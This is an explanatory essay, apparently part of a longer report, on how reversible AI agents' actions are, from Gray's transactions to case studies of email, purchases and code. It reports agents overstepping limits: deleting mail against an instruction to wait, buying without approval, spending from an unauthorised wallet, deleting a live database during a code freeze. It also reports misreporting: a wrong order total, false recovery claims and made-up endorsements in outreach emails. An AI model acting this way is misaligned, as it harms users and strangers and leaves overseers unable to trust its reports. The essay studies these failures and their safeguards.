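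In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray divided actions into three kinds. Nobody needs to undo an unprotected action, such as a change to a temporary file. The system can and must undo a protected action, such as an ordinary database change, if the transaction fails. Nobody can undo a real action, such as paying out cash or moving an airplane's wing. Gray illustrated this with Theseus, who could retrace his route out of the Labyrinth by following a string but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

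Gray proposed delaying real actions until the rest of the transaction had succeeded. A cash machine following this rule pays out last. The delay protects against crashes but does little about bad decisions. If an agent addresses an email to the wrong person, every step still succeeds and the email goes out.

Once a transaction is final, Gray wrote, only further transactions can alter its effects. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone makes a second payment. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to the old bookkeeping rule of correcting a wrong entry by adding a new one, never by erasing it. Asking for a dollar bill back after handing it to someone is likewise another action, as he later told Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, and the other person might refuse.

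One of Gray's examples looks like a job for an AI agent. A travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel, and then the customer cancels the trip. The bookings are with different companies and already final, so the travel agent has to cancel each one separately. Gray proposed that the system record each booking together with the transaction that would reverse it. If all else failed, that transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

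In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem used the name "saga" for a chain of steps in which each step has its own compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first. Before the system compensates for a completed step, other people can see it and act on it. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, lists further problems. A compensating step can fail, and a charge that the system had given up on can go through after the refund. Nobody can retract an email or a payout once a step has sent it.

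In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray said that 25 years of work on more elaborate transactions had brought little success. Designers had largely concluded that the accountants were right, and that the best anyone could do was run a new transaction to reverse the old one as far as possible.

### What an agent can still reach

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it (Kang, Cho and colleagues, *POLAR*, 2026). Researchers in reinforcement learning have treated reversibility as a matter of degree. In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents both to do their task and to return to their starting state, so that an agent could avoid states from which it was unlikely to return.

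Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty based on everything an agent can still reach. They compare the agent's current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty is:

**penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*))**

*R*(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it easily can. Suppose a room contains a vase, whole or broken, and a chair, on the left or the right. That makes four possible states, and a robot that does nothing could still reach them all. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. If it only moves the chair, it can move the chair back, so the penalty is zero.

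This gives "irreversible" an exact meaning in a small artificial world. In an office, somebody would have to list the possible states and work out how the agent could move between them, and no list would cover what a stranger remembers after reading an email. The simple version also counts every lost state equally, whether the robot has broken a vase or used up a match.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent posts a confidential figure on a company's public page, and an employee deletes the post four minutes later. Deleting it doesn't undo the disclosure, because some people have already read the figure and others may have copied it. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

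If nobody looked at the page in those four minutes, the company was lucky, but it will struggle to prove that nobody did. A developer has to classify the action before the agent performs it, so it makes sense to assume that a public post will have readers.

The rule is less clear about side effects. Suppose an agent edits a shared document, and the software automatically sends an email notification to everyone who follows the document. Waghmare and Sufi classify the edit by whether someone can restore the document, and ignore the notification. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts such notifications may choose a higher class, and that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

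Restoring a file can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to a file, made a later edit on behalf of a second writer, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file so that it could remove only the agent's change. It did this and kept the later work in all four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, and the method left the file unchanged.

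Gray described this problem in 1981. If one transaction changes a record and a second changes it again, he wrote, cancelling the first should not undo the second. He had a solution for addition and subtraction. If an agent adds five to a stock count and a colleague then adds three, the system can subtract five and keep the colleague's three, as long as the log recorded the change and not just the old total. "No one knows how far this trick can be generalized," Gray added. The method doesn't extend easily to two people rewriting the same sentence.

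In a database, the loss can be invisible. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the new row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a check that compared only the state before and after would have reported success.

Both cases can meet all three of the original conditions if the second writer is a colleague rather than an outsider, so the conditions are not enough on their own. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a firm also needs a recovery method it has verified and a way to protect later work. Their results show why verification matters. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor.

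A backup that only the hosting company can reach fails the second condition. The data may be safe, but the customer can't write it back, so deleting the live copy is R3. The host might restore it in an hour, in a week or not at all, and many customers won't know which until they ask. An agent can easily have permission to delete data that its owner can't restore.

An action's class can change when its refund window closes. If a hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a booking made on Monday morning is R2 at first but may be R4 by Wednesday. Kang and colleagues call this "bounded reversibility" and treat an action as reversible while a stated limit holds. Their system checks the limit before the agent acts, but the customer needs the window to be open when somebody notices the mistake. A shop that reviews its agent's bookings every Friday would find a mistake in Monday's booking after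 free cancellation had ended on Tuesday.

### Where researchers disagree

Experts disagree about whether a sent email is irreversible. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes: idempotent (their term for actions that change nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Their examples of irreversible actions are a settled financial transaction and the deletion of unique data without a backup. *Task-State Governance* (2026) also treats a mistaken notification as compensable, through a cancellation message, but its design requires the agent's undo screen to mark any effects that the system cannot automatically compensate for.

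The disagreement comes partly from a difference in purpose. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their instructions while an agent is working, so for them compensation succeeds if the result is acceptable under the new instructions. A second email is enough when a meeting moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, but it changes very little if the agent has told one customer what another bought. The agent uses the same tool in both cases, so a developer who must classify it without knowing what the agent will write has good reason to choose R4, even though this means more interruptions for harmless messages.

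Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has performed an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new instructions, it cannot fully satisfy those instructions. The proof follows directly from their definitions, so it doesn't help anyone decide which actions are irreversible. It does support the practical point that a better model cannot reduce the harm from actions already taken, though developers can make future mistakes less harmful by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel.

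The same researchers distinguish the agent's own context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the world outside it. Longer-lasting memory is harder to manage. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

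Real tools are hard to classify by reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The registry lists 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. Irreversible tools make up 57% of the 203 that change anything. That share is high partly because, as a precaution, each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. A tool that can run any database command counts as irreversible, even if people mostly use it for small corrections.

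Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools with help from an AI system, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings (51%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

The 51% figure doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because both sets of labels were judgments made with AI assistance, not known correct answers. The reviewer was a coauthor, and he approved in batches the ratings that the AI had proposed for 139 of the tools. Some of the AI's suggestions were plainly wrong. For example, it rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option to save the results to a file.

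The choice of tools to sample also lowered the match rate. The sample included every restorable and compensable tool, where disagreement was greatest, but only 34 of the 333 tools labelled as having no effect. If the match rate within each class held across the whole registry, about 74% of the labels would match, though that still wouldn't be an accuracy rate.

The reviewer agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels in the sample and 28 of the 34 R0 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved the other 30 to a higher class. Some disagreements involved different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent perform R1 actions alone and tell its user afterwards. If an action labeled R1 belongs in a higher class, the agent could therefore act without approval on something that nobody can fully restore.

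### How common irreversible actions are

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used downloads to estimate how use of public agent tools changed from November 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use. Many of these tools only edit files, so the figures don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best-known estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic had its model Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface. Claude labeled 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

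That is much lower than the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts in R4, but the two figures measure different things. The registry counts each tool once, while an agent may read files hundreds of times for every email it sends.

A small share of calls can still affect many tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of 100 calls included at least one would be:

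**1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%**

Real calls are not independent. One agent may send reminders all day while another edits code for hours and never contacts anyone. At a rate of 0.8%, a 100-call task contains 0.8 irreversible calls on average. If no task had more than one, 80% of tasks would include one. If they all occurred in tasks where half the calls were irreversible, only 1.6% would. Anthropic could not tell which is closer to the truth, because it examined each call separately and could not reliably link calls into tasks.

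The 0.8% depends on Claude's labels, and small errors matter a great deal when counting something rare. If Claude had wrongly labelled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If it had missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting customers' calls. Claude also could not always tell whether an agent was really trading shares or taking part in a test, so some of the calls may have been simulations.

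The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. A programming agent may edit the same file dozens of times before anyone else sees it, while a customer service agent acts irreversibly each time it sends a reply.

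## Agents that send email and make purchases

An agent's emails and payments reach people who never chose to use it. Once someone has read an email, nobody can undo that, but shops, banks and legislators have created several ways to reverse a purchase, usually at a cost to somebody. The damage that remains after a faulty agent is patched therefore depends heavily on whether it was sending emails or making purchases.

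### A cleared inbox

The best-known email accident of early 2026 happened in February, after Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave OpenClaw access to her inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Yue asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent started moving mail to the trash without her approval.

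Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears the limit, the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Yue's instruction to wait was lost during compaction, and the agent kept tidying. She was not sure this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and that she told a commenter she might have missed one.

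At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes. That worked because a program can't run commands after it has ended, whereas a chat message only gives the model more text to respond to.

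Accounts of the deletion became exaggerated as they spread. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". The commands in Yue's screenshots were narrower. One, for example, trashed messages older than 15 February that were not on a list to keep. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails and does not mention whether Yue recovered them.

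She probably could have recovered the messages. The commands went to Gmail, where a user can restore a deleted message from the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. In a company account, an administrator then has another 25 days to restore it. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, such a deletion is restorable (R1) for the first 30 days, hard to recover from (R3) while only the administrator can restore the message, and irreversible (R4) after that.

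Yue's accident fits ship-then-patch fairly well. Real use exposed a fault that weeks of testing had missed, she noticed it within minutes, and the mail was probably recoverable. She also bore the harm herself, and called the episode a "rookie mistake". Afterward, the agent wrote a rule into its memory to show its plan and get approval before acting, and assured Yue that it wouldn't happen again. This was a weak fix because it changed only one copy of OpenClaw on one computer, and the rule was another written instruction, like the one that had just failed. Even a proper patch from OpenClaw's developers would help only the owners who installed it.

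### Thank-you notes nobody asked for

Agents that send mail can do harm that no trash folder will reverse. Since April 2025 Sage, a non-profit organisation, has run the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers and Gmail accounts pursue goals set by the operators. In autumn 2025 these included reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game. Over two weeks, four agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote what they had made, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*

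Most of the emails contained false statements. The charity Heifer International had replied separately to two of the agents, declining their tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One agent described the refusal to the others as "social proof", and tens of emails later another was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. If the operators had made the agents better at finding addresses but no more accurate in their claims, more people would have received the false statements.

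By December the agents were finding real email addresses. Their goal for the week of 22 December was to do random acts of kindness, and the operators told them an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation, according to the project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). A Claude model wrote the narrative part of that record, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, but other evidence confirms the central events.

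On Christmas Day, one of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It sent the email about six minutes later, then checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the Sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages.

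These checks were thorough, but they confirmed only that the email had been sent. Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied to the agents with just the word "Stop."

On 26 December the operators changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and later that day the operators forbade those too, along with comments on GitHub. The first rule had covered only email, but the underlying fault was that the agents approached strangers without considering whether they wanted to be contacted.

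By mid-2026 the operators had added a human check. Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now request approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and the operators approve the message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. They added the check because the agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it.

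The check still depends partly on the agents following instructions. If the operators refuse a request, the system tells the agent not to send the message. Willison at first thought cutting off the agents' email accounts would be better, but realised that an agent with a web browser could sign up for a new one.

Agents may also reply without approval to anyone who has written to them first. This exception is reasonable because such people presumably expect an answer, but it leaves some of the riskiest conversations unchecked, since a stranger can write first to plant a prompt injection.

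Binksmith and Willison disagreed about how much harm the emails had done. Binksmith thought they had wasted very little of anyone's time. Willison objected to any agent sending unsolicited email to real people without human review, whether or not it made mistakes. For a single thank-you note, Binksmith's estimate is hard to dispute, but a sender can now produce hundreds of personal-looking notes with one request. *Laying it on thick*, by the writer Robin Sloan (May 2026), described a sharp increase in promotional email that seemed to come from requests to find 500 people and write to each individually. If each recipient spends one minute on the message, a request that took a minute to type takes up more than eight hours of other people's time.

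The AI Village also shows that operators can see what their agents are doing and still miss the problem. The operators knew about the emails by November, when they published an article about the false statements in them. They did not yet treat the sending itself as a fault, and the ban came about five weeks later, after people had complained. Binksmith acknowledged that it should probably have come sooner. Most recipients had said nothing, as people usually do with unwanted email, so the operators could learn very little from their silence.

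### Undo send and message recall

After a user clicks Send, Gmail holds the message for five to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings. The Undo Send button cancels the message during that time but cannot retrieve it afterward. This applies Jim Gray's advice to delay real actions, and it helps a person who spots a mistake immediately after clicking.

Gmail's Undo Send would have done little for the shop whose agent emailed order details to the wrong customers. The agent sent 300 emails over four hours, or one every 48 seconds. Gmail's longest delay is 30 seconds, so it would have been holding at most one of them when somebody noticed. A one-hour delay would have held 75, but a shop can't wait an hour to send a customer a password reset. Many agents also send mail through a programming interface, which bypasses the Undo button.

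Microsoft Outlook's message recall feature tries to remove a message after delivery. It works only when the sender's and recipient's mailboxes are on the same organisation's mail system, so a shop cannot use it to recall an email sent to a customer at another company. Recipients outside the organisation may instead get a second message saying that the sender would like to recall the first, which can prompt them to read the original. Even when a recall succeeds, a colleague may already have read or copied the message.

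Email satisfies the early premises of ship-then-patch better than the later ones. The AI Village's operators admitted that people had reacted more negatively than they would have predicted, so they learned something from real use. Their new instruction reached every agent within a day. But it did not undo the emails already sent, and none of the recipients had agreed to take part in the experiment.

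Who is harmed by an agent's email depends on what it contains. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026) recounts a summer 2026 report by the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton that her AI assistant, Instinct, had emailed someone without consulting her. Stanton called the email innocuous, so her main loss was some trust in the product. A message that reveals an illness or an affair could do far more harm to the person it describes, who may be neither the sender nor the recipient. People may also blame the wrong company. The email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with running the experiment.

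### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he writes that he logged the agent in to his grocery delivery accounts without thinking about the credit cards saved there, then walked away from the computer. A few minutes later his credit card app notified him of a purchase on Instacart.

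The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Operator had earlier found a dozen for $5.99 at another shop, which had a $20 minimum order. Operator also incorrectly reported the total to Fowler as $19.68.

OpenAI had anticipated this kind of mistake. In its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, the company said Operator should ask for approval before "submitting an order or sending an email". It told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests Fowler's case was not the only one. It had also begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. These changes would apply only to future purchases, and Fowler did not mention a refund.

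A similar mistake turned up 18 months later in Instinct, another company's agent. Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, relays an August 2026 Forbes report about the investor Jason Yeh. Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. Both men had asked an agent to look for something, and it committed them to paying. OpenAI's fixes to Operator could not have helped Yeh, because a company's patches change only its own products.

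In October 2026, sources at several US banks also described agents acting independently of what users had asked, according to Bonk (2026) in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*. Vogel writes that in one case an agent phoned a bank without authorisation to file a complaint.

Mistaken purchases are easier to notice than mistaken emails. Fowler found out within minutes because his card company reported the payment to him, and he would otherwise have seen it on his statement. No similar statement lists the people an agent has emailed. But agents may soon reorder household staples such as detergent and pet food by themselves, as Retail Today describes, and few people would notice an extra bag of pet food on a monthly bill.

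### Getting the money back

The simplest remedy for an unwanted purchase is to ask the shop for a refund. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed in June about shopping agents expected to complain to the Gap if his agent bought an unwanted blazer there, whatever the shop's terms and conditions said. The shop may well refund him to keep a loyal customer. But a voluntary refund depends on the shop's goodwill, so nobody can count on it when deciding how much freedom to give an agent.

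The law sometimes removes that uncertainty. Consumers in the European Union who buy goods online can generally withdraw within 14 days after delivery without giving a reason. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal button or a similar function. This right suits agents' mistakes well because nobody has to establish what the customer told the agent to do. The buyer normally pays the return postage, so the purchase becomes compensable (R2).

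The right has exceptions, including food that spoils quickly and restaurant bookings for a particular date, so it would not have covered Fowler's eggs or Yeh's table. The United States has no general right to withdraw from online purchases, but airlines there must allow free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours on tickets booked at least a week before departure. This helps a traveller who checks the agent's work the same day.

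Time limits like these can run out before anyone notices a fault. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of agent incidents, which lists 59 since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light. By then, deleted mail would have been gone from Gmail's trash for over a month, and even an administrator could no longer restore it. The European withdrawal period would usually have ended too. Incidents on a security firm's list probably take longer to surface than ordinary shopping mistakes, which appear on a card statement, but some agents' mistakes will clearly go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse them.

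If the shop refuses a refund, a customer who paid by card can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback. If the bank finds the complaint credible, it takes the money back from the shop through the card network. The shop can contest this with evidence, such as proof of delivery. A chargeback can succeed without the seller's cooperation, but its outcome depends on other people's decisions, which makes it closer to R3 than R2.

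Card networks and lawmakers designed the dispute process mainly for stolen cards and goods that never arrived. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. To count as unauthorised, the use must be by another person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the cardholder must receive no benefit from it. Fowler had given Operator access to an account with a saved card, and he received the eggs, so a bank could reasonably argue that the purchase fails both conditions, whether or not a program counts as a person.

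Monica Eaton, chief executive of the payment-dispute firm Chargebacks911, told TechRound that card networks built their rules around whether the cardholder authorised a transaction, but that it is unclear whether a customer who gives an agent general permission has done so. PYMNTS gives the example of an agent that misreads its user's preferences and buys a more expensive product. The customer might call the charge unauthorised while the bank calls it valid. Kiplinger was still asking *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* in November 2026, and Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections murky in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

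When the customer wins the dispute, the shop usually pays, although it only filled an order. Suppose a shop sells a $40 item that cost it $32. The customer gets a chargeback and keeps the item, and the shop's payment provider charges a $20 dispute fee. The shop has lost $52, more than its profit on six such sales. Shops with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or account restrictions, according to Retail Today. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a mistaken order does some of its harm before any refund, for example by tying up stock that other customers wanted.

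The premise that people harmed by a mistake either accepted the risk or are compensated is only partly true here. A refund compensates the customer by moving the loss to a shop that may never have agreed to sell to agents. If the refund fails, the customer bears the loss. The agent's maker, which is best placed to prevent the mistake, may pay nothing in either case. Ross Anderson described the same mismatch in cash machine fraud.

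According to Vogel, companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The injured person still has to show that the company was at fault. One of Fortune's interviewees said that for most unintended purchases, companies are negotiating liability with each other case by case, without a common standard.

### Spending caps and signed permission

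A customer can limit the loss by giving the agent a card with a spending cap. The cap works best when the bank enforces it, because the bank will decline any payment over the cap, even if the agent has misunderstood something. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because nothing connected it to the system that placed the orders.

Caps are crude, though. A $50 limit per purchase would have let Fowler's eggs through, and would also allow 40 such mistakes in a row, at a cost of up to $2,000. A limit on total spending prevents the second problem. Mastercard is itself preparing for agents that overspend, as reported by Ruth Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*

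Payment companies are also developing records of what the customer allowed. In September 2025, Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses mandates, statements the customer signs digitally so that others can check who signed them and whether they have been altered. If the customer is present, the mandate covers the exact contents and price of the basket. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the customer signs conditions in advance, such as the product, a maximum price and a deadline.

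In the same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which standardises how an agent and a shop complete a checkout. In the launch version, the agent gives the shop a payment token instead of the card number. The token works only for that shop, up to a fixed amount and for a limited time. These restrictions limit what a shop or thief can take, whereas a mandate is mainly evidence of what the customer wanted.

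The industry has begun to combine such schemes. In May 2026, AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent went to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, for joint development. According to Chargeflow, a company that helps shops with payment disputes, AP2 defines how to communicate a customer's consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how to store and check it.

If shops had required mandates, the two purchases described earlier probably wouldn't have happened. Fowler and Yeh had asked only for information, so neither would have signed anything that allowed a payment. Mandates are less useful when the customer does want to buy. Suppose Fowler had signed a mandate for a dozen eggs at up to $35, delivery included. Operator's purchase would have complied with it, and the signed record would have helped the bank reject his complaint. After a bad purchase, a mandate can leave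 a customer worse off than a vague instruction would.

Investigators also need to connect the mandate to the right transaction. In an August 2026 Fortune essay, a researcher who had studied data breaches notes that a shop may recognise the company behind an agent without knowing which agent placed the order, while the payment service may identify the same customer differently. Matching those records leads investigators to the purchase, but they still need proof that the customer granted the authority. An attacker can get around that proof too. The law firm Sheppard Mullin warned in comments quoted by PYMNTS that a compromised agent could follow its rules exactly after somebody has tampered with them.

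### Payments that are final by design

None of these remedies applies to most cryptocurrency payments. Once a network such as Ethereum has finalised a payment, there is no card issuer to reverse it. The money comes back only if whoever controls the receiving wallet returns it, so recovery is R3 if the customer can find that person and R4 otherwise. Sellers like this because a buyer can't take delivery and then cancel the payment, but it puts the whole risk of a mistaken purchase on the buyer.

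Cryptocurrency payments are usually final, but there are exceptions. Companies that issue tokens tied to the dollar can often freeze them, and in 2016 most of Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite its records after a thief took tens of millions of dollars' worth of its currency. Nobody is likely to organise a rewrite like that to reverse an agent's small mistaken purchase.

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI agent spent cryptocurrency that nobody had authorised it to collect or spend. The agent, an internal research model, was working on a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. After failing to obtain free tokens, it used a wallet that already held some. Grigera Naón (2026) reported the incident in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, based on OpenAI's disclosure.

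The incident was less serious than the headline suggests, since test tokens have little real-world value. But the steps would have been much the same with real money, and patching the model would not have returned it. If an agent buys a $40 pair of shoes by card, the user can request a refund from the shop or complain to the bank. If it pays in cryptocurrency, the user can only ask the shop. Whoever chooses the agent's payment method therefore also determines how much money the user can recover after a mistake.

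## Agents that run code

Programming looks like the safest work to give an agent because edits to a program normally stay in files the programmer controls, while emails and payments go to other people. Programmers have also spent decades building tools to undo their own mistakes, and those tools work just as well on an agent's.

Suppose a shop's programmer asks an agent to speed up the page where customers see their orders. The agent edits a separate copy of the code and runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still does what it should. Two tests fail, so the agent corrects its edit. The programmer reads the result and tries it in a staging environment, a test copy of the whole system filled with invented customers, before the shop releases the new page. If the page breaks anyway, the programmer can restore the previous day's files exactly with a version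 control program such as Git, which keeps a history of the project's files.

Almost all of this work is restorable (R1 in Waghmare and Sufi's classification). Tests catch many faults, a bad release may last only a few minutes, and most of the harm falls on the company that chose to use the agent. Ship-then-patch suits such an agent about as well as it suits a text editor, as long as the agent only edits files already stored in Git.

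### What version control leaves out

Git can restore only changes that somebody has committed, or saved to its history. If an agent deletes an afternoon of uncommitted work, Git cannot recover it. A few Git commands can also overwrite the shared history.

The larger gap is that Git records a program's text but not the effects of running it. If a faulty edit makes the shop's order page delete old orders, reverting the edit stops further deletions but does not restore the deleted orders. They were in a live database, which changes with every sale and which programmers normally keep out of Git. Some services try to close this gap. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the company's coding service saves the contents of an app's database along with its code, so users can restore both together.

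Cloud resources, the servers and storage that a firm rents from a hosting company, have the same problem. Many firms describe these resources in text files kept in Git. If an agent deletes a database, a programmer can use the description to create another in minutes, but the new database will not contain the deleted data.

Version control can make a leaked credential harder to remove. A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove it is allowed to do something. If an agent commits one to a public project, anyone can still find it in the history after it is deleted from the latest version. The owner has to replace it, as Replit's *Development and production databases* advises users to do when a database's connection details leak. Replacing the credential stops the old one from working, but it doesn't undo the copying of any customer records that someone has already accessed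 with it.

A coding agent can make the same kind of mistake in two places with very different results. A benchmark that records only whether an agent passed would count a broken order page and a deleted order database as one failure each. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, argues in *It's time to be right* for benchmarks that also measure how severe each failure is.

### Replit, July 2025

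Replit's customers build apps by describing what they want to an agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app this way. The app used a live database of executives and companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the program. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters and that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. His repeated instructions were therefore only text for the model to read, like Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent.

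On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database, including 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces the post in which he announced this on 18 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quotes the agent's messages identifying the command it had run. Commands of that type normally change a database's structure to match the code, and they can remove tables in the process.

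The command reached live data because the app had only one database. SaaStr had assumed that the development and live versions used separate databases, as they would at most software firms. Programmers who think they are working on a test copy will take risks they wouldn't take with live data.

When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback did not work for databases and that the agent itself had destroyed every version. Both statements were false. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Neon, which hosted Replit's databases, kept a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days, and Replit could restore a database to any moment in that period. If Lemkin had believed the agent for much longer than a week, the history might have expired, leaving the data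 unrecoverable.

SaaStr's account describes the agent's answer as a lie and an attempt at concealment. But it also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which suggests a more ordinary explanation, since a model that lacks the relevant facts will often generate a plausible answer anyway.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Within 72 hours he had announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, documentation access for the agent, and a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without letting it change anything. The separate databases were in testing before the end of the month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

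The separation was the strongest of these fixes because it does not depend on the model following an instruction. Replit's agent can now read a copy of the live database but cannot change the original directly. However, when a user publishes a new version, Replit applies any structural changes the agent made in the development database to the live one. It warns about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. A user who renames a column must confirm that it is a rename, or publishing will delete the old column and its data.

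The fix took much longer to reach old apps than new ones. Under the earlier system, a copy of an app could share a database with the original, and Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's post. Replit's guide still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both development and live data. Some users disliked having separate databases. In a forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one said the separation was annoying during active development, and another suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would remove the protection.

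None of this helped Lemkin recover his records, because the rollback that restored them existed before the patch. He told Fortune that the same thing would have happened even if he had understood these tools better, but that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the data.

### PocketOS, April 2026

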